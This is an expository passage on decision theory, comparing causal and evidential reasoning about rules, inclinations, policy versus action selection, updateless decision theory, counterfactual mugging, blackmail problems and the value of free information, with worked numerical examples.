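The formulas assume that X has no effect on Z, since they weight each observation by its ordinary probability P(z). In the earlier hospital example, the drug may itself cause inflammation. If it does, the formula fails for the rule "give the drug only to patients with high inflammation". In the records, half of all patients had high inflammation. Recovery was 50% among patients with high inflammation who got the drug and 80% among those with low inflammation who did not, so the formula gives 65%. But the records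 show inflammation after the drug had acted, so 65% is not the recovery rate for any rule a doctor could follow. The modeller needs separate variables for inflammation before and after treatment. Pearl likewise says that an action that can undo its own precondition requires a graph with separate variables for different times.

Rules can also be harder to evaluate from records than constant actions. If the records and the causal graph determine the effect of every rule, they determine the effect of every constant action, since a constant action is a rule that ignores Z. Pearl points out that the converse fails, because looking only at cases with one value of Z can create a correlation that the whole population lacks. Suppose anxious patients ask for a treatment and get it, severe illness makes recovery less likely, and anxiety is unrelated to severity. Comparing treated patients with untreated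 ones is then fair. Suppose also that patients have a scan if they are anxious or severely ill. Any scanned patient who isn't anxious must be severely ill, so among scanned patients the untreated are sicker than the treated, and the treatment looks better than it is. We can estimate from these records what treating everyone would achieve, but not what treating only scanned patients would achieve.

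Even when the options include rules, two different rules can have the same expected utility. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system whose users are equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and who watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive. If utility is 1 when the user watches and 0 otherwise, always showing comedy has an expected utility of 0.5. Showing each user what they like and showing everyone addictive content both score 1. To give these two strategies different scores, the modeller has to change the utilities.

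Whether do(X = x) can state a rule also depends on which variables the graph contains. Pearl allows the mechanism that determines X to be represented as a variable with an arrow into X. "Treat only type 1" is then one value of that variable, and choosing it is a constant action. This is convenient when the modeller is considering only a few rules, but the number of possible rules grows quickly. Ten possible observations and two actions already give 1,024 deterministic rules.

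### Actions as programs

Halpern and Piermont's language of actions includes rules. A basic action sets some variables to chosen values, or sets none. If A and B are actions and φ is a statement about the variables, then "if φ then A else B" is also an action, and A and B can contain further tests. They take this construction from Blume, Easley and Halpern's *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021), which derives a set of states from an agent's preferences between actions built this way but gives those states no causal structure.

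Halpern and Piermont describe the world with equations, one for each variable inside the model, and a context, which is a setting of all the background variables. To find what a program does in a given context, they

1. solve the equations with no intervention;
2. use the resulting values to decide every test, which leaves one basic action;
3. carry out that action and solve the equations again.

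The program's expected utility is the average utility of the final results, weighted by the probability of each context.

Their representation theorem has five axioms. The first, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs that, in every situation, prescribe each basic action the same number of times. "Treat only type 1" and "treat only type 0" together prescribe treatment once and no treatment once for each type, and so do "treat everyone" and "treat no one". An agent who thinks treating only type 1 is at least as good as treating everyone must therefore think treating no one is at least as good as treating only type 0. The cure rates fit this, since 90 + 30 = 60 + 60.

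The other four axioms supply the causal structure:

- In each context, the agent takes at most one complete description of the world seriously.
- After any intervention, every other variable has some value.
- Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- There are no causal loops.

An agent's preferences between programs satisfy all five exactly when some causal model, probability distribution over contexts and utility function represent the agent as maximising expected utility.

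These axioms can rule out reasonable uncertainty about the direction of causation. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether inflammation leads her colleagues to prescribe the drug or the drug causes inflammation. The first of the four causal axioms requires her to treat this as uncertainty about the context, with an arrow in one direction in some contexts and the reverse arrow in others. She then violates the ban on loops, because it applies to all contexts taken together.

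In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) let the agent spread her beliefs over several causal models, but they use a simpler kind of action. Each action is a constant intervention paired with a list of variables to observe afterwards, so an observation can affect later choices but not the intervention that produced it. In one example, a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, which he expects to raise utility from −2 to −1. People breed cobras to collect the money, and the actual utility is −5. The governor sees the snakes multiply and withdraws the bounty.

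This suits agents who are learning how the world works, but not the doctor, who knows how the treatment works and meets a new patient in each period. She can't predict the next patient's type from the last one's, so she stays at 60% however much she observes, unless the modeller adds a variable for the rule she follows. Halpern and Piermont's programs can express treating by type directly, although their theorem covers only a single decision, not a sequence.

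### When the agent knows only its own inclination

Suppose that no test for the type exists. A modeller can still write down "treat exactly the type-1 patients". Ward and colleagues define *contextual interventions*, which change a variable only in chosen background settings, including settings nobody can see. They use these interventions to define what an agent intends, which does not require anyone to carry them out. But it would be a mistake to give the doctor an option that depends on the patient's unseen type, because she could not follow it. Halpern and Piermont's tests may also refer to background variables, so a modeller who uses their language must check that the agent can observe every variable in the tests.

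But suppose each patient's type influences the doctor without her realising it, and always in the wrong direction, so that she feels inclined to treat all the type-0 patients and none of the type-1 patients. If she follows her inclination, she cures 30% of the patients. If she tosses a coin, she cures 60%. If she always does the opposite of her inclination, she cures 90%, as many as if she could test for the type.

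The doctor cannot learn this from either of the usual probabilities. Among patients of doctors who follow such hunches, 30% of the treated and 30% of the untreated recover, so P(cured | action) is 30% for both actions. In a randomised trial, P(cured | do(action)) is 60% for both. The doctor needs the expected outcome of doing x when she is inclined to do x', written E[Y_x | X = x'], where Y_x is the outcome that would occur if the action were x, and X is the action she would take if she followed her inclination.

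| | Treats | Doesn't treat |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to treat | 30% | 90% |
| Inclined not to treat | 90% | 30% |

Statisticians call the difference within the first row the *effect of treatment on the treated*. It compares the results of people who ordinarily get a treatment with the results they would have had without it. Here it is −60 percentage points, although the average effect over all patients is zero.

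The missing quantity can't be written as P(y | do(x), X = x'), because that requires one variable to have two values at once. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the action in two. The intended action X' keeps all the original causes, and the action the agent takes depends only on X' and on the agent's rule. Pearl's formula then applies, with the intended action as the observation Z. Halpern and Piermont's language doesn't need the extra variable, because its tests use the values from before the intervention. In that language, "if X = treat then do(X = don't treat) else do(X = treat)" means going against one's inclination.

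With two actions, the records and the trial are enough to fill in the table. The records give the two entries where action and inclination agree, provided that making people do what they would have done anyway changes nothing (one of Halpern and Piermont's axioms). The trial's 60% for treatment is an average over both inclinations, so 60% = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × the missing entry, which must be 90%. With three actions, the trial still gives one equation per action, but each equation has two unknowns, so subtraction no longer gives the missing entries.

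### The greedy casino

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) simulated a problem with this structure. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payout rates, such as slot machines. In their story, a casino has found that whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking together determine which of two machines he reaches for. The gambler doesn't know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and the casino sets the payout rates to exploit his habits. The machine he reaches for is in bold.

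| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine. State inspectors who assign players at random find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. A gambler who always plays the machine he isn't inclined to play wins 45% of the time, as often as someone who could see both hidden factors.

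In a second casino with different rates, the three approaches give different answers. Among people who choose each machine, machine 1 wins 40% of the time and machine 2 wins 15%, so conditioning selects machine 1. When players are assigned at random, machine 1 wins 35% of the time and machine 2 wins 37.5%, so intervening selects machine 2. Going against inclination again wins 45% of the time.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three simulated players, all based on Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws a value from each, and plays the machine with the highest draw. The first player ignored its inclination. The second recorded it as an ordinary observed variable and learned separate payout rates for each inclination. The third did this too, but took the payout rates for following its inclination from other gamblers' records, and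 used its estimates to favour the better machine early on. The table gives each player's average regret over 1,000 plays, which is the expected wins it lost by not always playing the best machine.

| | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Records inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses other gamblers' records | 0.94 | 4.71 |

More practice doesn't help the first player. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of plays, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes, because the machines in the first casino are equally good for anyone who ignores inclination. Recording inclination is enough to remove about nine-tenths of the gap between the first player and the third in both casinos. A player that uses the records doesn't have to learn what happens when it follows its inclination.

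For problems with more than two actions, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose randomising separately for each inclination. The experimenter interrupts people just before they act, notes what they were about to do, and then assigns an action at random. This measures every entry in the table, because a person inclined towards one action can be assigned another. No such experiment can directly measure other counterfactual quantities, such as the share of patients who would recover with treatment but not without it, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

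Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best rule based on inclination is never worse than the best rule that ignores it, because a rule based on inclination may give the same action for every inclination. The two are equally good if no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the outcome. They extend the result to sequences of decisions, where the inclination may belong to someone else. In their example, a shop's stock system has access to the manager's intended order. In each period, doing the opposite of what the manager intends succeeds 90% of the time and following the manager succeeds 10% of the time, so a system that ignores the manager's intention leaves useful information unused.

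### Is inclination just one more observed variable?

One reply is that none of this needs a counterfactual formula. If the doctor notices that she is inclined to treat, and knows how her hunches work, she can infer that the patient is type 0. Conditioning and intervening then both give a 30% chance of a cure with treatment and 90% without it. The tickle defence of EDT works in the same way, by adding an urge to the information i. On this view, the doctor's original formula failed because it omitted an observation and the rules that use it, not because of its supposition rule.

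The reply seems right about what the doctor should do, and the second simulated player's results support it. So the casino example is no reason to abandon either EDT or CDT. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl answer that a modeller can safely treat only some variables as context, and that deciding which ones takes causal knowledge the agent often lacks. The scanned patients illustrate the danger. In the three authors' model, inclination is safe to treat as context because hidden factors can influence the action only through it.

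Inclination is also harder to study from ordinary records than a variable like blood pressure. Such records contain both treated and untreated patients at most levels of blood pressure. But when people do what they feel like doing, inclination and action always match, so records of their choices never directly show what happens when the two differ. An agent has to find that out by experiment or, with two actions, by the subtraction above.

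Artificial agents may not have inclinations with hidden causes. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that a computer program's interface fixes its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program can usually see what the program's choices depend on. If the learner already conditions on all those inputs, the program's first choice gives it no further information. This argument applies to a program that learns from its own behaviour, but not to the stock system, whose manager may respond to things no one records.

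Going against inclination also works only while the inclination stays the same. The casino's payout rates depend on drink and blinking lights, not on what the gambler feels like doing. If switching becomes such a habit that he starts to reach for the better machine first, switching again takes him back to a 15% payout rate. The rule has to refer to the inclination he had when the payout rates were measured, and he should check from time to time that following it still pays more.

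A simple first check is to compare P(y | x) with P(y | do(x)). If they agree for both of two actions, each action has the same average outcome whatever the agent's inclination, so a rule based on inclination cannot raise the success rate. If they disagree, the inclination carries information about the outcome but may not help the agent choose. In the hospital where inflammation came first, 58% of the patients recorded as taking the drug recovered, whereas 70% would recover if all patients were given it. Subtraction shows that patients whose doctors were inclined to prescribe the drug would recover 58% of the time with it and 48% without it, while the other patients would recover 82% and 72% of the time. The drug adds ten percentage points in both groups, so the doctors should prescribe it whatever their inclination.

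## Choosing single actions or whole policies

In action selection, the doctor who can test for the type of disease waits for the result and then picks the best action. In policy selection, she compares complete policies before seeing the result, such as "treat only type 1", chooses the best, and then takes the action it prescribes for the result she gets.

With m actions and n possible observations, choosing a single action means comparing m options at a time, while choosing a whole policy means comparing mⁿ, because a policy can assign any of the m actions to each observation. With three treatments and eight test results, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 policies.

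The doctor does not need the longer list if she only wants to know what to do, because choosing the better action for each type as it comes up cures as many patients as the best policy.

### When the two agree

Let P(x) be the probability of observation x, and Q(x, a) the expected utility of action a once the agent has observed x. A policy π that prescribes π(x) then has the value

V(π) = Σ P(x) × Q(x, π(x))

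where the sum runs over observations. Each term contains only one of the policy's actions, so the agent can maximise the terms separately:

max over π of Σ P(x) × Q(x, π(x)) = Σ P(x) × (max over a of Q(x, a))

So picking the best action at each observation produces an optimal policy. An optimal policy must also prescribe a best action at every observation with positive probability, because otherwise changing the action there would raise expected utility. At observations with probability zero, it can prescribe any action.

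This short proof makes three assumptions:

- P(x) and Q(x, a) don't depend on the rest of the policy. This fails if something responds to the policy as a whole, such as a predictor or another copy of the agent.
- The agent can recombine policies branch by branch. This fails if a hospital has enough of a drug for only half the patients who would benefit from it.
- The value of a plan is the average of the values it will have after each observation. Expected utility guarantees this, because an average of averages is an average.

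The last assumption fails for an agent who scores a prospect halfway between its average and its worst outcome. She gets 0 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she chooses between 40 for certain and a second fair toss for 100 or 0. After heads, the 40 scores 40 and the gamble scores 25, so she takes the 40. But before the first toss, the plan to take the 40 scores 10 (an average of 20 and a worst outcome of 0), and the plan to gamble scores 12.5. She therefore gambles under policy selection but takes the 40 under action selection.

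### Two copies who must choose differently

The assumption that the rest of the policy doesn't matter caused trouble for an early version of updateless decision theory (UDT). Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post describes what was later called UDT1. It considers a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y.

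McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as follows. On input X, return the output Y that maximises

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one way that all the programs that matter to the agent could run, and U(E) is the utility of E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. The input specifies which output the agent is supposing, and the agent doesn't use it as evidence about the world. Whether that is sensible is a separate question from whether to select actions or policies.

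Dai then found a case that UDT1 can get wrong. Someone copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ, and nothing otherwise.

The copy that sees 1 compares A with B. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so suppose it assumes the other copy is equally likely to choose either. Counting both copies' money, A and B each have an expected value of 0.5 × $20 = $10. The other copy faces the same tie, and since they run the same program, they may well break it the same way. If they both take the first letter in the alphabet, for example, they choose A and get nothing.

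| Policy | On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Match the order | A | B | $20 |
| Reverse the order | B | A | $20 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |

The two middle policies are still tied, but the tie is harmless. Both copies search the same list in the same order, so they settle on the same policy, and either of the tied policies makes them choose differently. Policy selection works here because the copies break ties identically, which is also why action selection fails. Two agents with different programs would have no guarantee of choosing differently, since one might settle on matching the order and the other on reversing it.

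As LessWrong's page on *updateless decision theory* explains, this failure to coordinate led Dai to revise the theory. In the revised version, UDT1.1, the options are maps f from inputs to outputs. The algorithm finds the map f* that maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and then, on receiving X, returns f*(X). McAllister points out that the search doesn't depend on the input, so an algorithm that remembers f* never has to repeat it.

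UDT1 can produce the right behaviour with a suitable M, because its formula allows any M. If M(1, A, E) puts all its probability on the other copy choosing B, and M(2, B, E) puts all its probability on the other copy choosing A, then each copy sees that its own letter is worth $20 and the two coordinate. But whoever chose those probabilities had already worked out which policy the copies should follow. UDT1.1 finds that policy using only the probabilities of each policy's outcomes.

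A better tie-breaking rule isn't a general solution either. Suppose matching the order now pays $15 to each copy, while reversing it still pays $10. If both copies expect each other to reverse the order, neither has a reason to switch, because switching alone would lower the total from $20 to nothing, even though matching would bring in $30. Changing a single action can never improve the best policy, but the same can be true of worse policies, because the value of each action depends on the action the policy assigns to the other number.

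### Evidence from the next action or from the whole plan

Policies also matter when one agent acts several times. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent who alternates between acting and receiving a percept, meaning whatever it observes after the action, which carries some utility. An unchanging hidden state may influence both its actions and its percepts. The value of taking action a after a history h is

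V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × [u(e) + value of continuing after e]

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e. The theories differ in what replaces the dots.

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a and the plan for all later steps) |
| Sequential causal | P(e given h and do(a)) |

In all three theories, the agent has a fixed lifetime and must follow a plan that it would still endorse at every later step. An action-evidential agent treats only what it is about to do as evidence, whereas a policy-evidential agent also counts what it would do in situations it may never reach. The two evidential theories are equivalent in a one-step problem.

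One might expect a fourth theory, which intervenes on the whole policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that it would be the same as the third. For two steps, the proof starts by deleting the factors for both actions, which leaves

P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

Summing over the second percept gives the probability of the first. The last factor adds up to 1 whatever a₂ is, so the result doesn't depend on a₂. Summing over the hidden state then leaves Σ P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁), the same probability as intervening on a₁ alone. For longer sequences, we can sum over the later percepts one at a time in the same way, starting with the last.

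Conditioning keeps the factor P(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁). This factor can vary with the hidden state s and the first percept e₁, so a planned action can be evidence about both.

The causal theory has its own ambiguity, because its answers can depend on whether the modeller puts uncertainty in the hidden state or treats it as chance in the environment. A modeller can move uncertainty from the first to the second without changing the probabilities of any actions or percepts, and the evidential theories' answers stay the same. But if only one hidden state remains, the causal theory agrees with the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs where.

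### The kitten and the doctor

An extended version of the toxoplasmosis problem is meant to separate the two evidential theories. Half of all agents have the parasite. An agent can first see a doctor, who charges a fee worth 4 units of utility and removes any parasite. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected agent meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. As before, illness subtracts 10 units of utility, petting a kitten adds 1, and 80% of infected agents who meet a kitten pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones.

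Seeing the doctor is worth −4 on every theory. Both kinds of evidential agent would choose not to pet a kitten, so their alternative to seeing the doctor is to skip the visit and not pet the kitten.

The action-evidential agent reasons that without the doctor there is a 0.4 chance of illness and no kitten, and a 0.6 chance of meeting a kitten. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, its probability of infection falls to 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

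0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

so it sees the doctor. The causal agent would pet any kitten it met, which makes skipping the doctor worth −4.4, and it goes too.

A policy-evidential agent first conditions on its whole plan. This table gives the weight of each history that fits the plan, once the agent has skipped the doctor.

| History | Weight |
|---|---|
| Healthy, meets a kitten, doesn't pet | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
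| Infected, meets a kitten, doesn't pet | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Infected, meets no kitten | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

The infected histories have probability 0.22 out of a total of 0.62, so skipping the doctor has an expected utility of −10 × 0.22/0.62 = −110/31, or about −3.5. The agent stays at home because it takes the fact that it wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is less likely to be infected.

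But this result depends on the final 0.5 in the last row. The formalism requires an action at every step, so an agent that has already fallen ill must still make a second choice, even though it has no effect. The calculation gives this choice an even chance of fitting the plan. Without that factor, the last weight is 0.40, skipping the doctor is worth −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor as well. Its plan is now *bad* news, because an agent who meets no kitten automatically complies with "don't pet any kitten I meet", and only infected agents meet no kitten.

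Everitt and colleagues ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. They answer that most such plans fail, because the agent would no longer want to carry them out once it was raining. The idle choice weakens this safeguard, because its alternatives are all equally good and the agent would still be willing to follow its plan. If the agent plans an idle action with a probability of 1% after falling ill, skipping the doctor appears to be worth about −0.6.

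A plan can still be evidence if the modeller represents the agent's disposition directly. Suppose every agent either would or wouldn't pet a kitten, whether or not it ever meets one, and the 80% and 20% are the infection rates for these two dispositions. Then 20% of agents who wouldn't pet are infected, and skipping the doctor is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The policy-evidential agent stays at home for the reason the example was meant to illustrate. The formula in the paper, however, conditions on the plan rather than on the disposition behind it.

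A policy-evidential agent doesn't always stick to the best plan either. In another of the paper's examples, the agent may look inside box B before choosing in Newcomb's problem. At the start, the plan to look and then take only box B, whatever is inside, is worth $990,000 on the policy-evidential theory and $500,000 on the action-evidential one. But after looking, a policy-evidential agent prefers to take both boxes, so it can't adopt that plan and instead gets its $990,000 by refusing to look.

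### Paying $300,000 for a contract

The paper's contract case is about commitment. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing makes the predictor expect the agent to take only box B, so box B is full.

| Plan | Either evidential theory | Sequential causal theory |
|---|---|---|
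| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse to sign and take one box. The causal agent signs and then takes one box, because the penalty makes taking both boxes $1,000 worse than taking one. It pays $300,000 for a result that the evidential agents expect to get for free, apart from a 1% risk of an empty box.

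The causal figures in the last two rows assume an even chance that box B is full if the agent refuses. That is a strange assumption for an agent that knows it will take both boxes and that the predictor is 99% accurate. Its credence that box B is full should be 0.01, so refusing is worth $11,000. This more plausible credence raises the most it would pay for the contract from $499,000 to $989,000.

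All this depends on the order of events. If the offer comes after the prediction, signing can't change what is in the box, so the causal agent keeps its money and takes both boxes.

### Three things called policy-based CDT

Whether CDT takes one box when it chooses policies instead of actions depends on which of three theories people mean.

| Version | What the agent supposes | When it would happen | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
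|---|---|---|---|
| Policies as options | A different action at the boxes | After the prediction | Both boxes |
| Real commitment | A binding choice she can actually make | Before the prediction | One box |
| Hypothetical commitment | A binding choice she never had the chance to make | Before the prediction | One box |

Rewriting the options as policies does not change which one is better. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so her only policies are "take one" and "take both". The intervention is still on her choice of boxes, which comes after the prediction, so taking both is still better by $1,000. The proof about intervening on policies extends this result to problems with several steps.

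Ordinary CDT treats real commitment as an earlier decision. If the agent can bind herself before the predictor examines her, and the predictor detects her commitment with 99% accuracy, committing to one box is worth $990,000 and committing to both is worth $11,000. She therefore commits to one box, and later takes it because she has to. The contract works similarly, but it changes her incentives and leaves her free to choose.

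On the third version, the agent follows the policy she would have committed to, even though she never did. Barnett defends roughly this kind of theory in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Barnett holds that CDT is right to include causal dependence but goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it leaves out how predictions and simulations of the agent reflect her choice. On the resulting theory, the agent also does not condition on certain observations.

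This version saves the agent the price of a contract and applies even if she was never offered one. But it gives up the usual reason for being a causal theorist. At the boxes, she leaves $1,000 behind because of an effect that an earlier choice would have had, even though she never made that choice and nothing she does now has that effect. Its defenders also need to say which earlier moment counts, because she would have committed to one box an hour before the prediction but to both an hour after it.

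CDT recommends taking one box only if the intervention itself comes before the prediction. Going back to the agent's earlier *credences* isn't enough. If she uses the probabilities she held last week but still intervenes on what she does at the boxes, her credence that box B is full is the same for both options, and CDT again recommends taking both. When an author claims that policy-based CDT takes one box, the reader should therefore check which event the author is supposing, whether it comes before the prediction, and whether it happens in the story.

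### What policies cost

The number of policies grows extremely fast when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose it makes ten yes-or-no choices and receives a yes-or-no observation after each. It could face 1,023 situations when choosing, so it has 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. If the three assumptions behind the agreement proof hold, it can instead work backwards from the last choice and compare two actions in each situation, which takes 1,023 comparisons.

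Policy selection also requires the agent to foresee every observation. A doctor with a rule for types 0 and 1 has no instructions for a patient with a third type of the disease. She could add an entry for "anything else", but it would have to prescribe the same action for every surprise. With action selection, she only needs to decide how to treat the patient in front of her, and she doesn't need the probabilities of observations she never makes.

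A modeller can shorten the list by allowing only some policies. McAllister's version of UDT1.1 allows this because the modeller has to specify the set of maps that the algorithm searches. But the shorter list may omit the strategies that made policies worth considering. If the two numbered copies consider only "always A" and "always B", they are certain to get nothing. A restricted list can also break the assumption that policies recombine, and the best policy on it may then prescribe an action that the agent can see is a mistake.

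Before choosing among whole policies, the modeller can test whether it is necessary. The test is to hold the action at one observation fixed, change what the policy prescribes at another, and recalculate the action's value. If the value never changes, for any action at any observation, each action can be chosen separately. The doctor's treatment cures 90% of type-1 patients whatever she does with type 0. For the copy that sees 1, however, choosing A is worth $20 if the policy prescribes B on seeing 2, and nothing if it prescribes A.

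## Deciding whether to condition on what has been observed

Choosing among whole policies leaves open which probabilities to compare them with. The doctor can compare "treat only type 1" with "treat everyone" using the probabilities she had before the test, or the ones she has after reading the result. Let w stand for a way the world might be, whose probability doesn't depend on the policy, and let U(w, π) be the utility of following policy π there. The two formulas are then

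- before observing e: V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)
- after observing e: V(π | e) = Σ P(w | e) × U(w, π)

Any w that conflicts with e has P(w | e) = 0, so whatever the policy would gain or lose there drops out of the second sum. The second formula can still represent a policy whose benefits all lie in such w, but those benefits, however large, can't affect whether the policy is selected.

This makes no difference to the doctor, whose treatment of one type doesn't affect the other. The formulas can give different answers when the agent's response to an observation affects what happens in other branches or how likely the observation was.

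### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example, *counterfactual mugging*, in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $x, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent now sees tails. With utility equal to dollars, the policies of paying and refusing compare as follows.

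| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | x | −100 | (x − 100)/2 | −100 |
| Refuse after tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is better whenever x is above $100, and if x is $10,000, paying has an expected value of $4,950. After tails, paying loses $100 whatever x is. A reader can therefore test which probabilities an author has used by changing a payoff in a branch that the observation rules out and checking whether any option's value changes.

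Barnett points out that EDT and CDT both refuse to pay because both condition on tails. Barnett's own theory, which intervenes on the agent's policy before the toss, could recommend either paying or refusing. In a version with a demand for $5 and a prize of $1,000,000, paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 if the modeller leaves the coin random, and −$5 if the modeller fixes it at tails. Listing policies and intervening before the toss therefore leads to a recommendation to pay only if the modeller also leaves out the observation of tails.

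An updateless agent needn't pay everyone who tells this story. A swindler might keep tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then make the offer. Barnett answers that this is a different decision problem, in which paying loses money *ex ante* too. An agent that can't tell swindlers from honest predictors has to assign a credence g to having met an honest one. The expected value of paying is then g × (x − 100)/2 − (1 − g) × 100, which is positive for a prize of x = $10,000 if g is above about 2%.

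### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe one blackmail case that exploits EDT and another that exploits CDT.

In *evidential blackmail*, an artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. If there is a scandal or the agent would pay $100 million if sent a message demanding it, but not both, the researcher sends the message, which also explains this rule.

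Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays. The policies look very different before the message arrives (amounts in millions of dollars).

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, −100 | No message, −150 | −100.2 |
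| Refuse if the message comes | No message, 0 | Message comes, −150 | −0.6 |

The scandal is equally likely under both policies, so the agent's policy is no evidence about it until the message arrives. The message then creates a correlation between policy and scandal, much as the scan did among the anxious and severely ill patients. Among agents who receive it, all those who refuse have a scandal and none of those who pay do. Refusers do worse within this group only because they never receive the message unless they already have a scandal.

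There are two ways to avoid the mistake. A CDT agent takes the message into account but ignores the correlation between paying and the scandal, so it calculates that paying costs an extra $100 million whatever its credence in a scandal. An updateless evidential agent conditions on what it would do, but not on the message. Soares and Fallenstein say that the tickle defence doesn't help here. With a perfect prediction, the action remains evidence about the scandal even after the agent has noticed its own inclination.

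In *counterfactual blackmail*, the researcher has a computer virus that will crash the market and cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent sends $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only when quite sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, refusing would cause the larger loss, so CDT and EDT agents both pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

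An agent whose policy is to refuse loses nothing, because the researcher leaves it alone. If the researcher sometimes misjudges such agents, the expected cost of refusing is $150 million times the chance of a mistaken attack. This is less than the certain $100 million cost of giving in as long as that chance is below two-thirds. Replacing conditioning with intervention was enough to resist the first blackmailer, but an agent that intervenes on its action after seeing the virus still gives in to the second.

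Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by selecting policies, because one available policy is to do whatever conditioning on the observation would recommend. This is correct if we measure success with the probabilities the agent had before the observation. Their opponents doubt that an agent should keep measuring success that way once it knows more.

### When free information hurts

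In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent who maximises expected utility never has a reason to turn down free information. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a after observation e. Then

Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e)) ≥ max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. After any observation, the agent can still take the action that was best without looking, and switches only to something at least as good. For the doctor, the two sides are cure rates of 90% and 60%. A test that never changed her decision would neither raise nor lower the cure rate.

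The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Looking has no cost, and the agent doesn't mind knowing.
- The same actions remain available afterwards, and the agent conditions on what it sees and maximises expected utility.
- The probability of each observation is the same whichever action the agent takes, and looking doesn't change the situation.

Newcomb's problem violates the last assumption for an EDT agent that may look into box B before choosing. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so the agent's expected payoff from looking is only $11,000. If it doesn't look, it will take only box B, with an expected payoff of $990,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing inside the box.

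Good's proof uses the same P(e) on both sides of the inequality, but here the chance of a full box is 0.99 for an agent that will take one box and 0.01 for an agent that will take both. A CDT agent has a single credence that the box is full, so the theorem holds for it, but it gains nothing by looking because it takes both boxes anyway. An updateless evidential agent can look and still take only box B, so it expects $990,000 whether or not it looks. In 1% of cases, however, it sees that box B is empty and still leaves the $1,000 behind.

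*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a betting example from Frank Arntzenius in which information also harms an EDT agent. In the example, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each game.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. Whether the news is good or bad, the EDT agent bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than the $1 paid on the Yankees, and a losing bet costs $1 rather than $2. Over ten games it expects to lose $7, whereas without the predictor it would expect to gain $7. A CDT agent ignores the news and bets on the Yankees.

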